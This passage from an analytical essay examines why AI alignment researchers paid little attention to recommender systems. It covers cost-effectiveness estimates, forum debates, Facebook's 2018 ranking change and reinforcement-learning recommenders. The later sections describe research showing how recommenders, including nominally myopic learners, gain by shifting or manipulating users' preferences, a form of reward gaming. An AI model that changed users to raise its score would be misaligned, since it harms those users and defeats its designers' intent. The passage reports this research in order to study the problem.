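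The objection Vendrov and Nixon took most seriously was that companies would do the work anyway. If users want aligned recommenders, someone should already be making money from them. They answered that the research was still too difficult and risky for a company to fund, and that part of its benefit would go to everyone else. They compared it to AlexNet, the neural network that made modern image recognition popular. Google neither invented nor funded AlexNet, but invested heavily once it worked. On this account, aligned recommenders were inevitable, and effective altruists could only speed up their arrival. A single good paper might bring the turning point five years closer, or extra money might be completely wasted. Their middle estimate was that 10 to 30 people working for three to five years would bring it three years closer. They gave about a 30% chance that this picture was wrong in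 a way that would dramatically undermine the analysis.

### The arithmetic

To compare recommenders with other causes, Vendrov and Nixon estimated how much misaligned recommenders harm their users. Facebook's users spent about a billion hours a day on the site in 2017, and Netflix's spent 140 million. YouTube claimed more than a billion by 2019. They used a total of 2.4 billion, slightly more than the sum of these figures, and acknowledged that recommenders did not drive all of it. Dividing by 24 hours gives 100 million people using these services at any moment, or 100 million user-years per year. They assumed that aligned recommenders would make this time 1% better, which comes to 1 million quality-adjusted life years (years of life in full health) annually. For someone who spends an hour a day on these services, a 1% loss equals losing 36 seconds a day.

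The hours are fairly solid, but the 1% is a guess, which Vendrov and Nixon called conservative. They said the true loss could easily be a hundred times higher or lower, anywhere from 10,000 to 100 million QALYs a year. The upper figure equals all the time people spend on these services. It could be right only if that time were worth nothing to users, or if recommenders did great damage to the rest of their lives. Vendrov and Nixon thought the effects on the rest of life were probably larger than the 1%, if studies linking the services to poor mental health and weaker relationships held up.

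To estimate the spillover, they used two estimates from 80,000 Hours. The first was that the scale of AI risk is 3 billion QALYs a year. The second, from March 2017, was that doubling the effort on AI risk, then about $10 million a year, would reduce the risk by about 1%. They guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1 to 10% of the general alignment problem, and multiplied this by the 1% to get a reduction in AI risk of 0.01 to 0.1%.

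This multiplication does not quite work. The 1% is the reduction in risk that 80,000 Hours expected from doubling the effort, which falls far short of solving the whole problem. If aligning recommenders solved 1 to 10% of general alignment, and risk fell in proportion, the reduction would be 1 to 10%, a hundred times what they claimed. Their figure makes more sense if it means that effort on recommenders is 1 to 10% as useful for general alignment as direct effort. But on that reading, anyone who cared only about AI risk would do 10 to 100 times as much good by working on general alignment directly. The direct benefit to users, or the faster feedback, would then have to make up the difference.

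Vendrov and Nixon then converted their estimates into the logarithmic scores that 80,000 Hours used to rank problems, where a difference of about two points means a factor of ten.

| Benefit | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better recommenders for users | 8 | 6–8 | 6–7 | 20–23 |
| Lower AI risk, through spillover | 15 | 6–8 | 2–3 | 23–26 |

For comparison, 80,000 Hours gave climate change 20 and AI risk 27. The spillover scores three points higher than the direct benefit, which would make it about thirty times as important. The estimates behind the scores do not support a gap that size. Reducing a problem worth 3 billion QALYs a year by 0.01 to 0.1% would gain 300,000 to 3 million QALYs a year, about the same as the 1 million that users would gain directly. The gap comes from the solvability column, which rests on an estimate that doubling the effort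 might solve most or all of the direct problem but at most 0.1% of AI risk. That is a difference of several hundredfold or more, but the table allows only four points for it, or about a hundredfold.

The spillover total depends mainly on two inputs. One is the scale score of 15, which comes entirely from 80,000 Hours, so a reader who doubted that estimate would have to discount the whole row. The other is the guess of 1 to 10%, though Vendrov and Nixon could imagine worlds in which the right number was 0.1% or 90%. Those values would put the total anywhere from about 21, barely above climate change, to about 28, above AI risk itself. The direct total would move by four points if the cost estimate were wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. Neglectedness also depended on how it was defined. Thousands of people worked on recommenders, but Vendrov and Nixon thought that probably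 fewer than 100 worked full-time on making them serve users rather than increasing engagement.

The calculation leaves out every risk they conceded, including the first of their key uncertainties, that false confidence could make the spillover negative. Vendrov wrote that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything" and was computing them anyway. The numbers still help locate the disagreement, because someone who thinks recommenders have almost nothing to teach about general agents needs to change only one input to reject most of the argument.

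### Hoang's argument from recruitment

In February 2020 Hoang, who had called alignment urgent in his 2018 roadmap, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that aligning present-day systems should be the top priority, even for people who worried mainly about general agents. He said that worry was his own reason for caring about aligning present-day systems. He also complained of a sort of contempt within effective altruism for short-term work.

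Part of Hoang's case was that aligning powerful AI would probably take thousands of researchers from many fields, along with the engineers, managers and politicians who decide what companies build. Few of them would leave their current work because of a hypothetical future agent, but many could see that YouTube's recommender mattered. Hoang proposed recruiting them with the arguments they would find most compelling. The alignment field employed fewer than 100 people in 2016, so it had good reason to want a way to attract more.

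Hoang also thought the work would be good training. Anyone aligning a recommender has to combine the conflicting preferences of many users, a problem Leike and colleagues had set aside in 2018. They also have to persuade a large company to adopt the result, when most people there pay little attention to the side effects of its algorithms. Hoang thought the same would probably be true of the organisations that built general agents. Much alignment research left these difficulties out because researchers imagined designing the system themselves.

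He also argued that a better recommender would help with nearly everything else effective altruists cared about. It could show people accurate information about vaccines, effective charities, factory farming and the long-term future. Measles killed 140,000 people in 2018, for example, and he suggested that better information might have prevented a tenth of those deaths. As an argument about alignment, this is the weakest part of the case. Users might not, on reflection, choose a feed that promotes the causes its designers favour, and promoting those causes resembles the influence over people's opinions that Russell was warning about. Hoang might answer that people do want accurate information when they think about it, which is plausible for vaccines but less clear for videos about factory farming.

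A commenter replied that Hoang had shown the work was plausibly worth doing, but not that it was better than the alternatives, since he made no quantitative comparison. The commenter added that global health charities already had well-understood solutions that did not depend on better recommendations. Hoang pointed to Vendrov and Nixon's estimates and took their low confidence as a sign of how neglected the subject was. That is a fair point, but uncertainty about a cause's value does not make it more valuable than causes whose value is known.

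### How people responded

Vendrov and Nixon's post won an Effective Altruism Forum Prize for May 2019, so the community most closely tied to alignment research did notice the proposal. The prize reviewer liked its range of sources, careful analysis of what could go wrong and willingness to use numbers, but doubted the numbers themselves because it is hard to compare a year of better articles with a year free of malaria.

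The comments were more divided. An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender said he did not know what it would mean for it to be aligned. He thought users would certainly prefer its recommendations to random ones, and that Netflix in theory already had a reason to give people what they wanted, because it made its money from subscriptions. He asked what it would show about people's true preferences if recommending the documentaries they say they want made more of them cancel. Another commenter disputed that users prefer the recommendations to random ones. He had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they made him spend longer on the site than he wanted. As a minimal test, he suggested calling a recommender aligned if the user is better off because it exists.

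Several people thought the obstacle was incentives rather than missing research. One proposed that Facebook offer a switch to turn off inflammatory political news, which existing classifiers could identify. An author replied that 99% of users would never touch the switch, partly because they would not trust the system to interpret the phrase correctly. The author thought companies would optimise for a well-tested measure of value to users if someone gave them one, even if doing so reduced short-term growth somewhat, and cited Twitter's call for research on how to measure healthy conversation. Facebook's retreat from its "bad for the world" model is some evidence against this.

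A commenter, apparently Hoang since he linked to the 2018 roadmap as his own work, thought the post understated both the problem and the difficulty of solving it. Whenever a platform changes its ranking, creators change their content to exploit it. He suggested that aligning recommenders might even be harder than aligning a general agent, because researchers would have to get the objective right without a general agent to help them. He therefore considered recommenders a perfect place to practise.

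Another commenter worried that if researchers fixed recommenders with a method that could not scale to more advanced AI, they might lose the chance to make a scalable method standard across the industry. The commenter's example of a scalable method was iterated amplification, Christiano's scheme for building up human judgement with AI assistance. An author agreed that it was worth trying on recommenders, but said that the post was not proposing any particular method. Leaving the method open made the proposal easy to agree with but hard to act on. The authors had not yet decided which methods to try first, and were looking for collaborators to help them choose.

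The most sustained criticism came from Rohin Shah, a researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter. He found the evidence of harm weak and thought that people motivated by general alignment should work on it directly. A note added to the proposal in October 2021 conceded that the evidence linking recommenders to concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", but said that the main argument did not strongly depend on it. This is true of the spillover argument, but less so of the direct benefit, which depends on the 1% figure. The weak evidence mattered more to Russell's version, which depended on recommenders actually changing people. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a forum post of April 2021, called his claim "pretty bold and surprising".

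Five months after the proposal appeared, a reader asked whether effective altruists were paying the subject more attention. Some were, and other forum posts in 2020 linked to the proposal, including one on problem areas beyond 80,000 Hours' current priorities and another on whether social media algorithms were an existential risk. Research was slower to follow. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (2022), which set out to create a general simulation for testing alignment techniques on recommenders, found no earlier attempts to build on.

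## The explanation from priorities: future general agents came first

Alignment researchers may have passed over recommenders because many had entered the field to prevent a catastrophe caused by general agents, and a bad news feed seemed a small problem by comparison. Two other arguments supported the same choice. A recommender built to maximise clicks does what its owner wants, so it is arguably not misaligned, and thousands of people were already working on recommendation.

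### What the field was for

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy was about to make AI risk a major priority. He focused on "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and he put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more. He thought the risks he described "do not apply to today's AI systems", and he did not consider a catastrophic accident very likely. But he argued that the stakes were high enough to outweigh the low probability, even in comparison with the US policy issues that Open Philanthropy had taken on.

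Karnofsky discussed misuse, accidents, and a third group of harms that come from the widespread use of AI without any particular accident or misuse. His main example was automation that leaves people with worse jobs. A recommender that slowly makes its users' lives worse seems to belong in this group. He was less inclined to work on such harms because he expected them to develop gradually, leaving time to respond, and to do less extreme damage. He also thought they were somewhat less neglected. These reasons all apply to news feeds, though he was not writing about them.

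Others described the problem in similar terms. 80,000 Hours had introduced it a month earlier as the risk from machines "with abilities surpassing those of humans". Wiblin (2017) warned in *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* that technical safety problems could in the worst case threaten humanity's existence. MIRI had written its 2014 agenda for superintelligent systems. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), who was in charge of this area at Open Philanthropy, distinguished the risk that AI systems will not reliably do what people want from the risk that influential actors will react badly to advanced AI. A news feed could easily be an example of the first risk, but Dewey was writing about advanced systems.

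Christiano is the most informative case, because he had already written about news feeds. In August 2017, eight months after his post on the subject, Christiano (2017), in *Funding for alignment research*, offered about $120,000 to independent researchers. He wanted work on existential risk from AI that has irreversible unintended effects on society, "rather than causing short-term problems". (The date is the one at the top of the document. Christiano edited it later to say that he had stopped making grants, and it also lists awards from October 2017.)

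Christiano didn't mention recommenders in any of the 20 topics he suggested, although several would have suited them. One was how few human ratings a learning system needs. Another was whether a machine could learn what people would decide if they thought for longer, which is close to what he had proposed for the news feed. So he knew about the connection but directed his money elsewhere. He also expected to fund topics outside the usual paradigms of machine learning, which would have counted against most work on recommenders.

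Other funders followed the existing agendas. The Future of Life Institute's *Examples of Possible RFP Topics for 2018 Grants* (2017) drew many of its topics from *Concrete Problems* and MIRI's agenda, so examples chosen years earlier could still influence what people applied to do. One topic was how to learn what people want when human input is limited and slow to obtain. A study of recommenders could have fit that topic, since YouTube had trained on completed views because of similar limits on human input.

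The claim that Karnofsky's and Christiano's priorities caused the neglect of recommenders is an inference, though a fairly safe one in Christiano's case. Neither said that he had considered recommenders and decided against them.

### The case for working on general AI directly

Rohin Shah made the explicit argument against working on recommenders later, in comments written by October 2021 on Vendrov and Nixon's proposal. He argued that people motivated mainly by general alignment should do whatever seems best for general alignment, and he did not expect that to be work on recommenders. He thought being better suited to recommender work would not usually change this conclusion, because some kinds of general alignment research need the same skills.

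The proposal's own figures support Shah, at least if one ignores spillover. Vendrov and Nixon used estimates from 80,000 Hours that imply an extra $10 million a year spent on AI risk would gain 30 million QALYs a year (1% of 3 billion). They thought that about 100 more people might solve most or all of the recommender problem, which they valued at 1 million QALYs a year. At the $10,000 a month that Christiano was offering, 100 people would cost $12 million a year. Work on AI risk would therefore do about 30 times as much good for about the same cost.

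Vendrov and Nixon assumed that recommenders make the time people spend on them 1% worse than it could be. If the figure were 30%, recommenders would equal AI risk in the comparison. Vendrov and Nixon did not rule this out, since they thought their figure could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. But a researcher who already trusted the estimate for AI risk had little reason to switch to recommenders.

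Shah was not even confident that changing recommenders would help users. Suppose a company trains its feed on users' considered judgements, and the users disapprove of anything merely fun. The feed becomes dull and people stop using it, which Shah thought would probably be bad. Or suppose a company lets people ask for what they want in plain language, and they ask for evidence that their political opponents are terrible. A co-author of the proposal still thought such changes were likely to be hugely positive, even if recommenders were not causing any particular harm.

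However, caring most about general agents does not settle which systems to experiment on. Alignment researchers tested their ideas on Atari games and simulated robots, which posed no existential risk either. The same author made a similar point to Shah, saying that recommenders operate in a changing world and regularly face new situations, unlike systems in the toy environments that alignment researchers more commonly used.

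Priorities can therefore explain why few alignment researchers worked on recommenders for the sake of users. They can explain why so few used recommenders as test cases only if recommenders would also have taught researchers less than games did, or been harder to use. The second is quite plausible. Anyone could run an Atari game on their own computer, but only YouTube could experiment on its recommender. Opening recommenders to outside researchers was one of the changes the author hoped to see.

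Some people who focused on the far future still paid attention to present technology. Karnofsky suggested that questions about the misuse of surveillance and drones could be a starting point for thinking about the misuse of transformative AI. Vendrov and Nixon later treated recommenders as a similar starting point for technical research.

### Whose goals count

On some definitions, a recommender that maximises clicks has no alignment problem if clicks are what its operator wants. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, called an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly believes its employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges, is still aligned because it was trying to do what the employer wanted. Working out what the operator ought to want is a separate problem. Christiano said his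 definition was significantly narrower than some others, and he thought the problems it left out were much less urgent and probably needed different techniques.

The operator of a news feed is most naturally the company that runs it. If the company wants clicks and the software delivers them, the software is aligned, however the users feel about it. One commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's proposal objected that the algorithms already did what their creators intended, so the problem was political and did not need research. On this view, the remedy was regulation, more competition or a different way of making money, and alignment researchers had no special skill in any of these.

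But companies did not want clicks for their own sake. YouTube's engineers thought they had failed a tennis fan who clicked on one video after another without finding the match highlights. The recommender had done well on its target, clicks, without giving the company what it wanted, and that is a problem even if only the operator's wishes count.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, use two examples to distinguish failures of direct alignment, meaning alignment with the operator's goals, from failures of social alignment. In both, a man called Mark develops a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. In one example, Mark is dismayed by this. Direct alignment has failed because he specified too narrow a goal. In the other, he finds out and does not change course. Social alignment has failed because the system achieves its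 operator's goal but harms the rest of society. The software and its effects could be identical in the two examples, which differ only in Mark's reaction.

| Whose goals count | When a click-maximiser is aligned | What it would take to fix one that is not |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's (Christiano) | When clicks are what the company really wants | A better target, which the company already has a reason to adopt |
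| Users' reflective preferences (Vendrov and Nixon) | When users would endorse the feed after thinking it over | Better ways to learn what users value, and a company willing to use them |
| Society's (Korinek and Balwit) | When it does not contradict what society broadly agrees on | Laws, social norms or market pressure that make the company count harm to others |

The standard based on society is less demanding than it sounds. Korinek and Balwit point out that no general method can combine many people's preferences into one consistent ranking, a result the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-twentieth century. They therefore ask only that a system respect choices that have general or near-universal agreement. A feed that encouraged self-harm would fail this test, but one with more politics than some users like probably would not, because people disagree about how much is right. Many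 complaints about news feeds involve similar disagreements, and new technical methods cannot determine what the feed should do in those cases.

Christiano's definition may not count a recommender as aligned with its owner. He warned against assuming that a system is trying to do whatever engineers optimised it for. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but people do not try to have as many children as possible. He also thought it might not be meaningful to ask whether a system is aligned if it cannot recognise or communicate with its operator. A model that predicts clicks cannot recognise YouTube as its operator, so on this reading it is neither aligned nor misaligned. That would still give alignment researchers a reason not to study it, but a different reason from the claim that it already does what its owner wants.

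The definition also came too late to explain most of the neglect. Christiano first published it on 7 April 2018. Before that, he had used "the alignment problem" to mean building AI systems that share human values, including clarifying those values. In his 2017 call for proposals, he described alignment as building systems that "robustly advance human interests". A feed that wastes its users' time is misaligned by either description, so he needed a separate condition to exclude short-term problems. It seems more likely that people chose definitions that suited their existing interest in general agents than that the definitions turned them away from recommenders.

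Korinek and Balwit found that much of the literature did not address whose goals AI should be aligned with. Russell wrote about machines whose objectives are imperfectly aligned with "our own" without saying whether he meant the operator or all of humanity. A researcher could accept that wording whether or not they worked on news feeds. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* later defined alignment more narrowly, limiting it to systems "more capable than their designers".

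### The people already working on recommenders

Effective altruists prefer problems that few others are working on, and recommenders looked crowded. Vendrov and Nixon estimated, without giving a source for either figure, that thousands of people worked on recommenders but probably fewer than 100 of them were trying full-time to serve users' values. If the second figure is about right, work on serving users' values was no more crowded than AI safety had been a few years earlier, when it also had fewer than 100 people.

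The lower figure may leave out people who worked on parts of the problem under other names. In *What are you optimizing for* (2020), Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell described how companies had already changed recommenders to promote diversity, fairness, well-being and factual accuracy. Companies usually had people label examples, then trained a classifier on the labels. This had worked for a variety of issues, but companies dealt with them one at a time and seldom involved users. A classifier that catches clickbait, for example, does nothing about honest videos that people regret watching. The three researchers looked to alignment research for ways to learn complex values directly from the people affected. Hadfield-Menell had worked on this at Berkeley, so at least one alignment researcher thought the field could offer something companies lacked.

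Academics had also worked on some of these questions. They had developed ways to make recommendations more diverse and to balance the interests of several groups, according to Partnership on AI, and psychologists had studied how social media affects well-being. But Jannach, Said and colleagues, who work on recommenders themselves, complained in *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (2024) that the vast majority of research effort goes into increasingly sophisticated models. If that was still true in 2024, academics are unlikely to have studied these questions adequately before 2020.

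A commenter on the proposal asked what one more person would add. The commenter argued that the problem had already received a huge amount of attention, so people who built recommenders probably knew about it, and a newcomer might take a job from someone with the same concerns. The commenter offered to reconsider if a survey showed that people in the industry were ignorant of the risks or too optimistic about them, but nobody produced one. Another commenter, apparently Hoang, reported that he had spoken to people in many fields, including AI safety researchers, and that after about half an hour nearly all of them admitted they had overlooked the problem. This is weak evidence, since people often agree with someone who has just spent half an hour persuading them.

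A more basic difficulty was that the Netflix engineer who did not know what alignment would mean had no way to measure it, so he could not tell whether his team was making progress. Asking users did not help much, because only a small fraction gave any ratings. Each app is a tiny part of a person's day, he wrote, and most people do not want to spend that time improving it.

One reply suggested that Netflix ask subscribers whether it was improving their lives and compare the answers with how often they let the next episode start automatically. It also suggested giving less weight to videos watched late in a long session, then checking whether people began to search for things instead of accepting whatever came next. These experiments are reasonable, but someone would still have to decide that searching is better than letting the next episode play.

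The engineer's question makes it harder to believe that others were already solving the problem, because someone whose job was to improve one of the world's best-known recommenders did not know what solving it would mean. It also helps to explain why outsiders stayed away, since a problem is hard to start on without a measure of success. Netflix may once have been closer to a solution. Another commenter recalled that around 2009 its recommender seemed to focus almost entirely on predicting how highly users would rate films, which made it much easier for him to find good ones. He thought Netflix had since moved to worse measures, and that few people seemed to have noticed the earlier benefits.

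Shah asked why altruists should expect to do better than the people already at these companies. He saw an advantage for them only where a company's incentives differ from what is good for people, but then the company also has a reason not to use their work. Where its incentives are good, the company has a reason to do the work itself. Vendrov and Nixon tried to avoid this dilemma by arguing that the research was too risky for any one company to fund, but that companies would adopt the results. Their argument assumes companies would accept some loss of engagement in return for a better product.

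### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook provided a test of this in January 2018, when it began to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". Christiano had told Wei Dai in 2016 that he expected companies to move in this direction, and Dai had doubted it. Partnership on AI reconstructs the change from Facebook's public statements. In late 2017 Facebook published a summary of research on social media and well-being, which reported that talking with people they care about can be good for users, while passively scrolling through posts may make them feel worse. Mark Zuckerberg then announced that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping users find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful interactions.

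Facebook could not directly observe whether an interaction was meaningful, so it asked a panel of thousands of users to name the most meaningful content they had seen, on Facebook or elsewhere. By this account, it used the answers to train a model that predicted meaningful interactions, and moved posts up the feed based on its predictions. This resembles Christiano's proposal for the news feed, except that Facebook asked people what had been meaningful rather than what they wanted to see.

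Facebook also accepted a drop in engagement. It told investors that related changes involving video had reduced the time people spent on the site by about 5% in the last quarter of 2017, or 50 million hours a day. That figure does not measure the effect of the new ranking, and it covers only the short term. When YouTube penalised clickbait, engagement fell at first but recovered within a few months. Still, a company that cared only about engagement would not have chosen to lose 50 million hours a day, even temporarily.

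It is much less clear whether users benefited. Facebook published no evaluation of the effect on well-being. It had inferred from earlier research that meaningful interactions would make people better off, and it did not ask users whether this was the right goal. The ranking formula could also fail to reflect that goal. It counted a reshare for much more than a like, which could put an angry post above a friend's photograph. Although Facebook said it had changed its target to improve well-being, the new target still rewarded some of the behaviour that critics disliked.

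In his newsletter of 22 April 2020, Shah said he was surprised by how much effort Facebook seemed to have made, even though he was often optimistic about companies' incentives. If the recommender was still mostly harmful, which he did not claim to know, he saw two explanations. Good recommendations might be very hard to make from users' sparse feedback, or Facebook might only want to look as if it cared. He leaned towards the first but thought the two were very hard to tell apart.

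The two explanations have opposite implications for someone deciding whether to work on recommenders. If Facebook was willing but did not know how, outside research could have been valuable even though the company employed thousands of engineers. If Facebook was mostly protecting its reputation, it would probably have ignored a better method that greatly reduced engagement. The way it later weakened its "bad for the world" model suggests that it would sacrifice engagement for improvements only up to a point. But it did sacrifice some, so outsiders' best opportunities were probably methods that helped users a great deal while reducing engagement only a little.

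Partnership on AI expected recommenders to be easier to align than general AI, because researchers can learn from watching how existing systems behave. Shah was less sure, because Facebook's models might be unable to predict what would improve a person's well-being, in which case no choice of target would fix them. A general agent should be able to predict this at least as well as a person can, so the only remaining problem would be getting it to act on those predictions.

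## The explanation from capability: recommenders looked too weak to teach much

In 2021 Rohin Shah gave a reason to expect that working out how to align recommenders would teach researchers little about aligning general AI systems, whatever effect recommenders had on their users. He wrote that the core feature of AI alignment is that the AI system acts deliberately and makes plans in new situations, and he thought recommenders did neither.

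Vendrov called this the real crux and replied that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning were "definitely capable" of producing and carrying out complex new sequences of actions in pursuit of an objective. (Reinforcement learning trains a system on the rewards that follow its actions, including rewards that arrive much later.) Shah asked how he knew. Most systems Shah had come across seemed to him better understood as repeating what had worked well in the past. The only possible exceptions he named were AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, very large projects that had mastered board games and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Neither named a recommender that would settle the question.

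Researchers had expressed related doubts before 2020. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that the risks he had in mind did not apply to the AI of the day, and *Concrete Problems* expected systems that only give recommendations to do limited harm. These doubts were about harm, while Shah's was about what researchers could learn, and a harmless system can still be useful for experiments. Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment is closer to Shah's point because it depends on what a system is trying to do. Anyone who took that definition literally already had Shah's reason for ignoring recommenders, though it is only an inference that anyone applied it to them.

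### Reinforcement learning in use by 2019

Shah's description fits most recommenders of the time. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes practical recommenders as largely predicting a user's immediate response and ignoring the effect on later behaviour. Reinforcement learning was mostly confined to restricted domains because it was hard to run at scale. Early attempts in 2005 and 2007 covered hundreds of items and a few thousand users. But between November 2018 and June 2019, engineers at Facebook and Google described three much larger systems.

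Facebook's system decided whether to send notifications to people's phones. The company had previously predicted how likely each notification was to lead to a click or a meaningful interaction, and combined the predictions in a weighted sum, much as it did for the News Feed. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a replacement that estimated the total future reward from sending each notification and from dropping it, and sent the notification if the total for sending was sufficiently larger. The reward counted people's activity on Facebook, less a penalty for each notification sent. Engineers also kept the share of notifications sent close to its previous level, so the system could not raise activity just by sending more.

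In a live test, the new system at first performed about as well as the old one, then overtook it as it retrained daily on the results of its own decisions. Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions, but give no percentages. A second version, for people who manage Facebook pages, learned from several weeks of data. Several weeks is a long horizon for a commercial system, but this one chose between only two actions and did not rank anything.

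YouTube used reinforcement learning for a harder problem, picking candidates from millions of videos. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how YouTube trained one of several programs that supplied videos to a separate ranking model. The algorithm, REINFORCE, adds up the reward that follows a recommendation, in this case over the next 4 to 10 hours. It then makes the same recommendation more likely in similar circumstances, in proportion to that sum, which is close to simply repeating what worked.

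The system could not try out recommendations freely, so it learned mostly from records of what earlier versions had shown. Those records can bias it towards the videos shown most often. Suppose the old system showed video A 90% of the time and video B 10% of the time, and B earns twice the reward. Without a correction, the new system ends up recommending each video in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old system showed it, so A (0.9 × 1) still gets 82% of the recommendations and B (0.1 × 2) gets 18%. Chen and colleagues fixed this by dividing each example's weight by the probability that the old system would have made that recommendation. In a live test, the correction nearly tripled the share of recommendations from outside the old system's favourites. People watched 0.53% more videos, but total viewing time did not change significantly.

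A further correction, which accounted for YouTube showing several videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85%. Adding some data from randomised recommendations raised it by 0.07%. An engineer who had worked on music recommendations at a large technology company later wrote that even a 0.5% gain in a secondary measure was a major win, so 0.85% is respectable. But each test compared one version of the reinforcement learning system with another, so none measured how much YouTube gained by using reinforcement learning.

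The third system, SlateQ, did make that comparison. Ie and colleagues took the model that ranked videos on YouTube's homepage and replaced its prediction of immediate engagement with an estimate of total engagement over the following days. They kept the same inputs and network structure. In a three-week test on a small fraction of users, the new version produced sessions with significantly more engagement time. They showed the size of the gain only in a chart and did not publish how many days the estimate covered.

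| System | What it decided | How far ahead it counted rewards | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon (Facebook) | Whether to send a notification | Unstated for most users; several weeks of data for page managers | "Significant", with no figure |
| REINFORCE (YouTube) | Which videos to pass to the ranking model | 4–10 hours | 0.85% more viewing time from one correction, compared with an earlier version of the same system |
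| SlateQ (YouTube) | How to rank the homepage | An unpublished number of days | More engagement time than a myopic model, shown only in a chart |

None of these systems planned by working through possible sequences of recommendations. SlateQ, for example, learned to estimate how much engagement usually followed a video under the existing system, then favoured the videos with the highest estimates. Judging by the evidence from 2019, Shah was mostly right about how recommenders worked.

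Vendrov had a point too, since a system can exploit the later effects of its actions without planning them. Ie and colleagues first tested SlateQ on simulated users whose interests shifted as they consumed documents. Each user started with 200 units of time, and each document used up 4 units, less a bonus if the user found it satisfying. The recommender could therefore keep users for longer by shifting their interests towards topics with better documents, even if those topics interested them less at first. Average engagement per session was 159.2 for random recommendations, 166.3 for a myopic recommender and 174.6 for the best long-horizon version, which also recommended documents of much higher average quality.

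The system could score well by changing what users wanted, and Google did not hide this. In the simulation, such changes were good for users because the engineers had linked long sessions to high quality. If angry or misleading documents had kept people for longer, the same algorithm would have been rewarded for nudging them towards those. This is the mechanism Russell warned about, although the system had no model of politics and did not plan.

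### When it pays to change the user

The strength of the incentive depends on how much weight a system gives to future clicks. Engineers usually set this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A click k items from now counts γᵏ times as much as a click now. At γ = 0 the system is myopic, and at γ = 0.95 a click 20 items away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one.

Suppose a user clicks on moderate items with probability 0.5 and on extreme items with probability 0.3. Each extreme item also has a 0.2 chance of permanently turning the user into someone who clicks on extreme items with probability 0.9. (The numbers are invented.) If γ is 0.95 and the recommender shows only moderate items, the expected discounted clicks come to

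0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 10.

A user who has already changed is worth 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18 clicks. Let V be the value of showing extreme items to a user who has not changed yet. The first item brings 0.3 clicks on average. After that the user is worth 18 with probability 0.2, and still V with probability 0.8:

V = 0.3 + 0.95 × (0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × V),

which gives V = 15.5. Pushing extreme items therefore earns about half as many clicks again. A myopic recommender would never do it, because it compares 0.5 with 0.3 and stops there.

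The two strategies break even at a surprisingly low discount factor, about 0.71. A common rule of thumb is that a system with discount factor γ looks about 1 ÷ (1 − γ) items ahead, so here it would need to look only three or four items ahead. The threshold is this low because users in the example are so easy to change. If p is the chance that a single extreme item changes the user, pushing extreme items is the better strategy when γ is greater than 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4p).

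| Chance that one extreme item changes the user | Discount factor above which pushing extreme items pays | Roughly how many items ahead that is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.714 | 3.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.962 | 26 |
| 0.002 | 0.996 | 251 |

If people change slowly, only a system with a long horizon gains from changing them. YouTube's REINFORCE system counted rewards for at most 10 hours, so it could have gained only from changes that paid off the same day. It also had fewer chances to cause such changes than a feed of posts would, because someone might scroll past 250 posts in an evening but will not watch 250 videos. Facebook's notification system for page managers had a longer horizon, but it could only send or withhold alerts, which is a limited way to change what someone wants. Unless people change very quickly, the systems of 2019 therefore had less opportunity to gain from changing users than the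 term "reinforcement learning" suggests.

### How myopic training can still change users

A myopic recommender seems safe in this example because its training doesn't reward it for changing anyone. In a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and other alignment researchers pointed out that this protection is fragile. They used content recommendation as their example of a system that alters the people it learns from. Three of the paper's four authors, David Krueger, Shane Legg and Jan Leike, had also worked on the 2018 agenda on reward modelling, which did not discuss recommenders.

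Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) published a fuller version the next year, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They start with a recommender that a company judges by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can become more accurate by making better predictions, or it can make its users easier to predict, by changing them or driving some of them away. They call the second option a form of cheating. When a training method fails to find this option, as many do, they call the incentive hidden. They ask whether an apparently harmless change to the training method could reveal it.

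One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own past self. In each round the learner either cooperates or defects. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner passes the test if it defects, as a learner that maximises only the current reward should. If it cooperates, something has led it to give up current reward for future reward, which its designer did not intend.

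Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which engineers train many copies of a learner at once, regularly replace the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly vary settings such as the learning rate. Many learners in large populations then failed. Each still maximised only its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate were better off a round later, so selection kept them.

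Even without any selection, setting a learner's discount factor to zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour. The researchers set Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, to ignore all future rewards this way, and in three of five runs it still cooperated 80–90% of the time. The learner usually repeated its previous action, so most of its experience was of cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, or defecting after defecting, which earns −½. Its experience rarely showed that defecting earns more than cooperating in the same situation.

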